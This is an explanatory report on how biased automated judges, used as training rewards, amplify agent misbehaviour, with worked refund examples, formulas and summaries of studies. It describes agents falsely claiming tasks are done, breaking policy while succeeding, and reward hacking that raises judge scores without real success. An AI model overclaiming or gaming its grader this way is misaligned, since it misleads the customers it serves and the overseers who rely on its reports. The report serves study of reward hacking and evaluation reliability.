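# Proxy success rates as training rewards: how a biased judge is amplified, and when to use the score only for monitoring

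## Proxy success rates, judges and the training pipeline

A proxy success rate is the share of an AI agent's episodes that an automated judge marks as successful. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks, usually in many steps and with tools such as a search function or a database connection, and an episode is one attempt at one task. Technical papers often call the agent a policy, meaning a source of outputs with certain probabilities. The judge may be a second language model with grading instructions, a grader that works through a written list of criteria (a rubric), or a reward model, which is a network trained to score outputs. Developers use the proxy success rate as a substitute for the true success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the people concerned would conclude, after a full check, that the agent did the task.

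A proxy success rate can be higher or lower than the true success rate, because judges fail some good work and pass some bad work. When developers train the agent on the judge's score, most of the harm comes from false passes, which are failed episodes that the judge marks as successes. Developers often train on this score because reinforcement learning needs a score for every episode, and they can seldom check that many episodes in full.

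### Why a judge stands in for true success

Suppose a customer-service agent for an online shop handles a refund request. It looks up the order, reads the refund policy, tries to issue the refund and writes a closing message. When the refund does not go through, the agent can report truthfully, for instance that it has sent the request and the payment is pending, or it can overclaim and tell the customer that the refund is done. The judge reads only the transcript, where an overclaim looks much like a finished job and may well look better than an honest account of an unfinished one.

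Salesforce, a business-software company, advises verifying a refund in the billing system rather than in the chat, by checking whether the invoice changed, whether the refund completed, and whether anything changed that should not have. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction in general terms between the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide's sample refund task combines a language-model grader, which looks for empathy and a clear explanation, with a check that the refund record reads "processed". Without the record check, the grading would be roughly the same as that of the judge in this report's refund example.

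Such a judge can have sensible instructions. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language-model judges on a retail refund agent, lists eight duties for the agent, the last of which is to assert only what its observations support. An overclaim breaks that rule, but a judge can enforce the rule only as far as it has evidence of what happened.

In a test environment, the record check costs little because the developers own the database. Live tasks are harder to check because a refund may settle days later in a bank's system, and a research report has no database row that shows whether it was any good. People can grade these tasks instead, but Anthropic rates human grading as slow and expensive as well as the gold standard. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a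 label from a strong AI model at less than a cent. Even a small academic training run can score 256 outputs at every step. Over a thousand steps, that would come to about $256,000 at a dollar per label, against less than $2,560 at under a cent. Properly checking an agent's episode also takes longer than quickly comparing two chat answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) explains that the true checker is usually too expensive or technically out of reach, so a cheaper, imperfect one replaces it. This substitution happens even where the checking looks objective. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that unit tests cover only some of what a program must do, and that automatic maths graders usually ignore the intermediate steps.

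### From outputs to a trained agent

The standard way to train a model on a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces several outputs for each prompt, and people compare them and mark which is better. A reward model learns from those comparisons and can then score outputs that nobody has looked at. In the last stage, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward outputs that score higher. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this method standard, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for the comparison stage and 31,000 for the last stage.

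Most reward models rest on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts r until the predicted preferences fit the recorded ones. The record is thin, though. A comparison says which output is better and not why, a limitation that Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, put at the root of a whole class of failures. If the refund agent's better episodes also tend to end on a confident note, nothing in the labels separates the good work from the confidence, and the reward model may credit both.

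Many teams now replace parts of this chain with AI. A language model can make the comparisons instead of people, or a prompted judge can score each output against a rubric, with no reward model. For maths and code, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that AI feedback scales well but may carry over the judging model's biases. It adds that production teams rarely run the pipeline only once and keep updating the data, the reward models and the test prompts.

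In most versions the last stage maximises a quantity with two parts:

average score − (1/β) × KL(agent ‖ starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it here, one samples outputs from the agent as it is now, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the agent minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and averages. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows fast when the agent favours outputs that the starting model would hardly ever produce. β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts and the harder training pushes toward high scores. (Lambert and many others attach β to the penalty itself, so in their formulas a larger β means less pressure.)

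The penalty keeps the agent's output close to the kind the reward model was trained to score, as Hahm and colleagues explain. It measures only distance, so it penalizes a drift toward finishing more refunds as much as an equally large drift toward claiming to have finished more.

Several algorithms can train an agent on these scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples outputs from the current agent, raises the probability of those that score above what a second network predicted, and clips the incentive for large changes so that one batch cannot move the agent far. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and instead draws a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. An attempt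 that the judge wrongly passes gets the same weight as a real success. In the usual form of GRPO, every word in an attempt shares that weight, so a false closing sentence is reinforced as much as the correct order lookup before it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of outputs, making the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. If a judge picks the preferred outputs, the model still learns the judge's preferences. Best-of-N draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Rejection sampling, or filtering on passes and retraining, draws and scores outputs in the same way, then fine-tunes the model on those the judge passed. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. This filtering also moves probability toward whatever the judge passes, although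 it can look like data cleaning.

### Bias and noise in the score

A judge's score has three components:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise.

The division of judge error into bias and noise comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test environment built around it. Bias is error in the same direction whenever an output has a certain feature, such as great length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is error unrelated to the output's features. Nobody can tell the two apart from a single score, because true quality is usually unobservable.

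Noise and bias in a judge's scores can both be manageable when the scores are only used to estimate how well an agent does. Noise averages out over many episodes, and a stable bias can be measured on a sample and subtracted. Training is different because it changes which outputs the agent produces. Random errors don't favor any particular way of writing, so they make the training signal less precise but give the agent nothing to exploit. If the judge overrates some feature, however, the agent can learn to produce it every time.

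The pass/fail case makes this exact. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of failed episodes that the judge passes, and b the share of successful episodes that it fails. Then

proxy success rate = a + (1 − a − b) × s.

This is the averaged form of an equation in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers in RLVR. If the errors are random, a and b stay fixed and the proxy is a linear function of true success. As long as a + b is below 1, the proxy rises exactly when true success rises, but less steeply. For example, with a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and s = 0.6, the proxy is 62 per cent. Now suppose the errors are systematic and training teaches the agent features that fool the judge, so that a rises to 0.5 while s falls to 0.5 and b stays the same. The proxy rises to 70 per cent. Although the judge is unchanged, its false-pass rate has risen because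 the agent now sends it different failures.

Reward hacking is raising the judge's score without raising true success. Wang and colleagues define it as average bias growing during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy still rises while true success declines.

Egashira and colleagues directly compared random and systematic checker errors. They trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. When they flipped rewards at random, moderate error rates slowed learning, but the models ended up about as accurate as with a clean checker. When they made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word, the results depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word and did mostly correct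 arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off below that reached with a clean checker. With "python", the model began to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and accuracy dropped from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi. The checker's overall error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen, and accuracy could collapse even when the checker gave very few false passes at first.

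Random errors in the reward can also do harm. In Gupta and Joshi's review, one model still reached 72 per cent on a maths test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, against 76 per cent with clean rewards, but another collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped. With a fixed training budget, random errors can also leave the agent less accurate at the end. Some systematic errors, however, are harmless. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that a wrong score on outputs the agent almost never produces has a negligible effect, and that scoring a mediocre output too low can even help by keeping the agent from settling on it. A bias is therefore dangerous to the extent that it favours bad outputs the agent could realistically produce.

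Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. A team that replaces human raters with a language-model judge gets cheaper and more consistent scores, but by this rule the scores are also more biased. Training tolerates noise better than bias, which it can amplify.

### One number as reward or as monitor

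A team can use the same pass rate as a reward or as a monitor. The pass rate is a reward when the team uses it to shape or select the agent, whether through reinforcement learning, filtering training data, building DPO pairs or picking the best of several trained versions. Picking the best version is best-of-N applied to whole models instead of single outputs. The pass rate is a monitor when the team only tracks it and keeps it out of rewards, data filters and model selection. If it drops suddenly or jumps without explanation, someone reads transcripts or checks the billing records.

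The uses should be kept apart because of Goodhart's law, an old idea from economics that Lambert cites in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before any training on the judge's score, the refund agent may write that the refund is complete mostly when it is. A judge that relies on that sentence will then be right most of the time, so its pass rate will be a fair guide. Once the sentence earns reward, the agent can learn to write it whether or not any money has moved, which removes the correlation that made the judge accurate.

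A biased judge stays biased when its score is used only for monitoring. Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth among the weaknesses of monitoring live systems, and a judge that accepts overclaims will count them as successes in monitoring as readily as in training. The two uses can also overlap, since an engineer who keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the success rate rises is optimising the score by hand. But that process is slow and involves a person, whereas a training run can have the judge score hundreds of outputs at every step and adjust the agent toward those that pass.

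## How automated judges misjudge success

Besides false passes, a judge can give false failures, marking successful episodes as failures. Researchers usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes, so false passes lower it. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes, so false failures lower it.

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still give very different results. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 runs by phone-operating agents, and then compared the labels with the verdicts of language-model judges. On the 205 runs from one test suite, AndroidWorld, a judge built on GPT-5.2 and one built on a Qwen model each agreed with the students 88.8 per cent of the time. Their precision and recall imply these counts:

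| | GPT-5.2 judge | Qwen judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 63 | 91 | 78 |
| False passes | 4 | 18 | |
| False failures | 19 | 5 | |
| Success rate | 31% | 44% | 38% |

The GPT-5.2 judge underestimates the success rate by seven points and the Qwen judge overestimates it by six, so they are about equally bad for measuring it. The Qwen judge is worse for a team that keeps the passed runs as training data, because 20 per cent of the runs it passed were failures, compared with about 6 per cent for the GPT-5.2 judge.

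False passes do more damage than false failures when a team uses a score to select outputs. In rejection sampling, a false pass adds a failed episode to the training set for the model to imitate, while a false failure only discards a good example, which the team can replace by sampling again. False failures do more harm in reinforcement learning than in rejection sampling, because training then makes some good work less likely. But they tend to become less common, since the agent produces less of the work that the judge wrongly fails and can often find another approach that the judge accepts. False passes become more common because training rewards the behaviour that caused them.

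There is limited evidence for this asymmetry in training. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained copies of one agent on different judges and measured true success with AndroidWorld's own checker. At their best points in training, the copy trained on the GPT-5.2 judge reached 42.6 per cent on the easier tasks and the copy trained on the Qwen judge reached 39.9. The two tied on the full task set at the end of training, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. A third judge, built on the smaller GPT-5-mini, made 11 false passes but only 5 false failures, and its agent did better than either, at 45.4 per cent, which suggests that a judge can also be too strict.

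### Judges against experts on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,302 runs by four language-model agents on web tasks such as shopping, posting in a forum and updating records in business software. Six experts labelled the runs. On a subset that two experts labelled separately, they agreed about success 89.3 per cent of the time, which gives a rough idea of how well any judge could do.

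None of the 12 judges reached 70 per cent precision, so at least three in ten of the runs they passed were failures. The most precise, a simple prompt for GPT-4o, had 69.8 per cent precision and 83.1 per cent recall. The hand-written rules that come with the tasks were more precise, at 83.8 per cent, but their recall was only 55.9 per cent, so they missed more than four in ten successes. In one task, for example, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the name by itself.

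On WebArena, one of the five task sets, the experts gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 55.1 per cent, compared with 64.1 from the GPT-4o judge and 30.8 from the rules. The judge's error also varied by agent. It overstated the GPT-4o agent's success by about 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by about 19, so it ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts had scored it 9 points lower. Subtracting the bias measured on one agent from another agent's score would therefore still give the wrong answer. On one set of office tasks, the judge instead understated the success of two of the four agents.

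Many of the false passes occurred because the judge accepted the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated in its reasoning that the filter was on. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

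These judges ran on models from early 2025 or before, and judges built on newer models can do better. In the phone study, the best judge, built on Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human labels on 90.9 per cent of runs. But accuracy ranged from 76 to 91 per cent across all the combinations of model and judging method, so a recent model doesn't guarantee a good judge.

### Confident endings and polished failures

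Agents sometimes claim success on tasks they failed, like the refund agent that tells a customer the money is on its way when it isn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a simulated environment whose final state shows whether the agent did the task. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed to have succeeded. GPT-5.2 did this in 13 per cent of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

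Advani then tested whether five judge models could tell false successes from real ones, using AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen failure as worse than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on it. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, trained on labelled runs, reached about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, so the transcripts contained useful clues that the judges mostly missed.

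Advani paired runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted it could not finish. The judges scored the honest run as the worse failure in 70 to 82 per cent of pairs, although the outcome was the same in both. If such a judge's score were used as a training reward, the refund agent would earn a higher reward for claiming the refund had gone through than for admitting it hadn't.

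Length may have a similar effect. Studies have long found that judges prefer longer chat answers, and Advani reports a version of this for agents on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks. The judges saw only a list of each agent's actions, and they seemed to treat longer, more complex lists as a sign of completion. The AppWorld evidence is weaker because the comparison included only failed runs, so it could not show whether the judges recognised success.

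Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to correct this leniency by rewriting the judge's instructions. "Over-crediting" means passing failed runs, and "reward-free" means the judge scores a run without access to the environment's success check. They began with a generic rubric and had the judge score runs with known outcomes. A language model then compared the judge's mistakes with the true labels and proposed a revised rubric. After many rounds, they froze the version with which the judge's scores best matched the labels on a separate set of runs.

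Of 62 new customer-service runs, 52 were failures. The judge passed nine of these failures with the generic rubric and six with the revised one. That is a third fewer, although the paper describes it as about half as many. The three failures that passed only under the generic rubric were airline runs with smooth endings, and the judge using that rubric scored them between 0.85 and 0.90. In one of them, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked.

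Three runs are weak evidence, and the judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters. On a second test, based on shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failures. Showing the judge four labelled examples, a common way to improve a prompt, raised its false passes on the customer-service runs to 17.

When success is rare, a judge that wrongly passes few failures can still be wrong about most of the runs it passes. In the same data, only ten of the 62 runs succeeded. The revised judge passed eight runs, of which two were successes and six were failures. Those six were just 11.5 per cent of all failures, but a team that filtered its training data with this judge would have trained mostly on failures.

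### Right outcome, wrong procedure

A database check catches an agent that claims a refund it never made, but not one that makes a refund the company's rules forbid or misinforms the customer along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call these cases corrupt successes. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They then had GPT-5 check whether the agent in each run obeyed policy, described policy correctly, did what it said it did, reported data accurately, followed the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. They counted a success only if it passed all six checks.

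| Agent | Retail, outcome only | Retail, with procedure | Airline, outcome only | Airline, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of recorded successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, the stricter standard also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral. In the airline runs, GPT-5 most often broke the rules by taking actions the policy did not allow, while Mistral most often did so by getting data wrong, for instance by miscalculating refunds or inventing flight details.

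The reliability of the lower figures depends on the standard and the judge. The test is all or nothing, so a slightly wrong statement about policy disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. The judge was a language model, and in GPT-5's case it graded its own runs. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline runs it flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent. This check found few false alarms but did not measure how many violations the judge missed, so the real share of corrupt successes could be higher.

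Whether a corrupt success is a false pass depends on what the people concerned count as completing the task. If an airline would reject a booking change that broke its rules, even a database check that passes the change is too lenient.

### Self-preference and the strength of the judge

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal rival, once in each order. The researchers measured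 self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model picked its own answer both times, minus how often it picked a given answer in pairs that did not include its own.

The bias was common, but its direction varied. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 per cent. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 42 per cent.

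More accurate judges were not reliably less biased. Thirteen of the models picked the better answer in at least 80 per cent of clear-cut pairs, but six of them still noticeably favoured their own answers and four noticeably disfavoured them. These results depend on which answers the two scoring models rated as equal in quality, and those ratings matched human groupings in about 80 per cent of deliberately difficult cases.

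Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cast doubt on how much of judges' apparent self-preference is real. They tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on material with no writing style. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and the judges rated the selections. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Labels did affect the ratings. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The researchers also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty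 on hard questions.

Removing the writing style also removes one suspected cause of self-preference, a model's familiarity with its own phrasing. So the study shows that the bias is not a general preference for a model's own choices, but leaves open whether judges prefer their own prose. In the phone study, the Qwen judge was less likely to pass failed runs by an agent from its own family than the general pattern predicted, and the GPT-5-mini judge showed no clear difference. A team that trains an agent using a judge from the same family still has reason to test for self-preference, but the evidence that judges reward confident claims is stronger.

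More capable judges did not reliably avoid the other biases either. The two reasoning models among Advani's judges, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were no better than the rest at spotting false successes. On AndroidWorld, GPT-5.2 gave fewer false passes than GPT-5-mini but was less accurate overall, because it marked so many successful runs as failures.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

The most favourable results come from judges that are given more than a transcript. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) presents proxy state-based evaluation, a method that imitates a database check without a real database. Each test scenario lists the user's goal, the facts of the account, the account's correct final state and what the agent should do. Language models simulate the user and the tools. Another model, the state tracker, infers from the conversation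 record what the database would now contain, changing an entry only if a tool reported that the action succeeded. A judge then compares this inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

The judge agreed with two independent human experts more than 90 per cent of the time. The simulation also rarely made up information, with the simulated tools doing so in 1.3 per cent of runs and the simulated user in 0.7 per cent. This is good evidence that a judge can do well when someone has written down the correct final state and the judge can read the tool results, but live work often lacks both.

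Chuang and colleagues also used the judge to select training data. Training a model on its own runs that the judge had passed raised its completion rate on new scenarios from 65.6 to 67.1 per cent, and training it on GPT-5's passed runs raised the rate to 77.3 per cent. The same judge produced these rates, so they are proxy success rates and would include any gain from learning to pass the judge without getting better at the task.

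An agreement rate above 90 per cent can hide serious bias, because it counts every mistake alike. In Advani's customer-service data, false successes were about 6 per cent of all runs. A judge that passed all of them and got everything else right would agree with the database about 94 per cent of the time, but it would also reward every overclaim. PayPal's state tracker makes this failure less likely, because a claim in the chat doesn't change the account state it infers, but the agreement rate alone could not rule it out.

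A judge's accuracy also depends on how often the agent succeeds. In Quinn and colleagues' test, a rule that failed every run without reading it would have been right 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the generic judge and 77.4 per cent for the revised one. If the agent nearly always succeeded, a rule that passed every run would score just as well.

Counting false passes and false failures separately avoids this problem, and which count is more useful depends on the purpose. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared 30 combinations of model and judging method and found that precision was unrelated to how well a judge ranked agents, while measures that balance both kinds of error predicted it well. A judge chosen for its rankings may therefore select training data poorly. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges on a live transaction agent, criticizes most research for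 measuring whether a judge ranks outputs as people do rather than which defects it misses. It recommends using the measured rate of missed defects to correct a team's reported quality figures.

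## How optimising a fixed judge multiplies its bias

The refund agent gives a simple case for calculating how fast training amplifies a judge's bias, with figures invented for illustration.

Suppose the agent overclaims in 20 per cent of its episodes, telling the customer the refund is done without having confirmed it. The refund has gone through anyway in 40 per cent of these episodes, so they count as true successes, compared with 60 per cent of the honest ones. The judge gets every honest episode right and so passes 60 per cent of them. It passes 80 per cent of the overclaiming ones, made up of all the true successes and two-thirds of the failures. At the start, the proxy success rate is 64 per cent, the true success rate is 56 per cent, and the judge is right about 92 per cent of episodes.

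The team now keeps the episodes that passed and retrains the agent on them. Out of every 100 episodes, 48 honest ones and 16 overclaiming ones pass, so overclaims make up 16 of 64, or 25 per cent. If the retrained agent reproduces that mix, overclaiming has risen from 20 to 25 per cent in one round. The odds of overclaiming have grown from 1:4 to 1:3, a factor of 4/3, which is the ratio of the two pass rates, 80 to 60.

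### The covariance rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong, but their theorem covers any behaviour and any fixed reward. The agent that maximises the standard training objective, reward minus the KL penalty, has a simple form:

trained probability of an output = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z.

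Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting agent's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between the agent and this reweighted distribution. That divergence is smallest when the two are identical, so no agent does better than the reweighted distribution.

Let g measure the behaviour of interest, for example 1 if an episode contains an overclaim and 0 if it does not, and write w for the weight exp(β × reward). The trained agent's average of g is the starting agent's average of g × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g leaves

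change in the behaviour = Cov(g, w) / Z.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, here taken over the starting agent's outputs for a given prompt. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, whatever the reason. Overclaiming can increase even if the reward has no term for it, as long as episodes with overclaims tend to score higher.

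The round of filtering fits this formula if an episode's weight w is its chance of passing, so that the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1. The average of g × w is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. The difference is 0.032, and dividing it by Z, which is 0.64, gives 0.05, the increase of five percentage points.

When β is small, the change is roughly β × Cov(g, reward), without the exponential. In the refund case, this approximation gives 4.6 points instead of 5. Shapira and colleagues also show that the same expression holds at every later stage if the covariance is recalculated over the agent's current outputs, so the drift continues as long as the behaviour and the reward are positively correlated in those outputs.

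For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting share of outputs with the behaviour, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The sign depends only on whether m₁ exceeds m₀. The size also depends on p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the agent almost always or almost never behaves that way. Had the refund agent overclaimed in 1 per cent of episodes instead of 20, the first round would have raised the figure only to about 1.3 per cent.

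Because the weights are exponential, rare outputs with very high scores matter more as β grows, and they can reverse whether training makes overclaiming more or less common. Suppose every overclaim scores 1, while honest episodes score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time. Overclaims have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 they also have the higher average weight, about 1.65 against 1.35. At β = 2 the honest episodes have an average weight of 41 against 7.4, so training would make overclaiming rarer. If a few overclaims score far above everything else, training can instead make overclaiming more common even though its average score is lower. Comparing average scores before training therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when optimisation is light.

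Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting agent's outputs that score no higher than a given output. If there are no ties, best-of-N selects that output when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so its probability grows by a factor of N × U^(N−1), and

change in the behaviour = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

With N = 16, an output at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while the median output almost never appears. This formula is exact for best-of-N, but training only approaches the ideal that the exponential formula describes.

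A judge that gives only a pass or a fail produces many ties, which limit how much best-of-N can amplify its bias. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that, with such a judge, drawing more outputs makes it more likely that at least one passes but does not change the share of passes that are real. For the refund agent, best-of-N with a pass/fail judge can raise overclaiming to at most 25 per cent, however large N is. Raising it further requires either a graded score, which can rank some overclaims above the other outputs, or more rounds of retraining.

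### Ten rounds with a biased judge and with a random one

Suppose the team repeats the filtering and retraining, and the pass rates and true success rates for each kind of episode stay the same, so only the mix of episodes changes. Each round multiplies the odds of overclaiming by 4/3 again, so after ten rounds they are almost 18 times as high as at the start.

By comparison, a judge that makes no systematic errors but gets a random 15 per cent of all episodes wrong passes 57 per cent of honest episodes and 43 per cent of overclaiming ones. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of overclaiming by about 0.75.

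| | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased judge** | | | |
| Overclaiming | 20% | 51% | 82% |
| Proxy success rate | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| True success rate | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Judge agrees with the truth | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| **Random judge** | | | |
| Overclaiming | 20% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Proxy success rate | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| True success rate | 56% | 59% | 60% |
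| Judge agrees with the truth | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A team that chose the judge that agreed more often with human labels at the start would have picked the harmful one, which agreed 92 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for the other. The harmful run also looks better on a chart of the proxy score alone, because its score rose by 12 points, against 3 in the other run.

The random judge does slow the agent down. A perfect judge would have brought overclaiming below 1.5 per cent in seven rounds instead of ten. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the same result for GRPO under random errors. It sorts outputs into good and bad and finds that the direction of learning depends on J, the share of good outputs that the checker passes minus the share of bad outputs that it passes. Bad outputs die out if J is above zero, with errors affecting only the speed, and take over if J is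 below zero. In a Python coding task with random errors added to the test results, a small Qwen model improved when J was above zero and got worse when it was below, as predicted.

That reassurance does not extend to biased judges. The random judge has J = 0.70. The biased judge starts higher, at 0.82, because it passes every real success and only 18 per cent of failures. After ten rounds its J is still about 0.42, but true success has fallen by 12 points. J averages over all failures, whereas training in this example responds to the difference in pass rates between honest and overclaiming episodes.

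Bias accumulates because it pushes in the same direction every round. The biased judge raises the log-odds of overclaiming by 0.29 each round, or 2.9 over ten rounds. Random errors favour honest episodes in some rounds and overclaiming ones in others, so they largely cancel out. With 1,000 episodes per round, chance alone would typically shift the log-odds by only about 0.1 in an early round and about 0.3 over ten such rounds. These random shifts would be larger with smaller batches.

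Repeated rounds of filtering and retraining have the same effect as raising β. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models retrained on their own outputs after someone has picked the favourites. It proves that, if each favourite comes from a large enough pool, t rounds of retraining give the same result as reward training with a KL penalty and β = t. Ten rounds therefore optimise ten times as strongly as one. Without fresh data, the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs.

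### What the refund example leaves out

The example's largest simplification is that the agent learns only how often to overclaim and never gets better at processing refunds. It controls its closing message but not whether the payment goes through. At the opposite extreme, the agent could copy the passed episodes perfectly, outcomes included. Of the 64 episodes in every 100 that the biased judge passes at the start, 56 are real successes, so after one round every episode would pass and 87.5 per cent would be true successes. Overclaiming would stop rising at 25 per cent, because every episode would already pass. Real training falls between these extremes, and true success can rise for a while before the growth in overclaiming outweighs the growth in skill.

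The example also has nothing that holds the agent near its starting point. If half of the training data in each round came from the original agent, unfiltered, overclaiming would level off at about 26 per cent instead of reaching 82. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that mixing in reference data every round bounds the drift. A KL penalty with a fixed β has a similar effect, because the agent moves toward the reweighting for that β and then stops.

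Real training algorithms do not follow the ideal formula exactly. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the speed of change depends on the square of p(1 − p), so a rare behaviour grows much more slowly at first than in the refund example. Lowering the starting rate of overclaiming from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would slow its initial growth by a factor of roughly 260, compared with 16 under the ideal formula. The model covers random errors, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has produced an equivalent theory for GRPO when the agent can exploit the errors.

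Retraining a model on its own outputs has effects separate from those of selection. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) finds that repeated retraining usually leaves a trait unchanged or weakens it, and that when a trait does grow, the model's text tends to become incoherent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), filtering outputs with a reward model and retraining on the best ones made models more sycophantic but reduced other misbehaviour, including reward hacking. The study attributes the increase to selection and the reductions to training on self-generated text. This fits the covariance rule, but it also means that retraining can weaken a behaviour even while the judge favours it.

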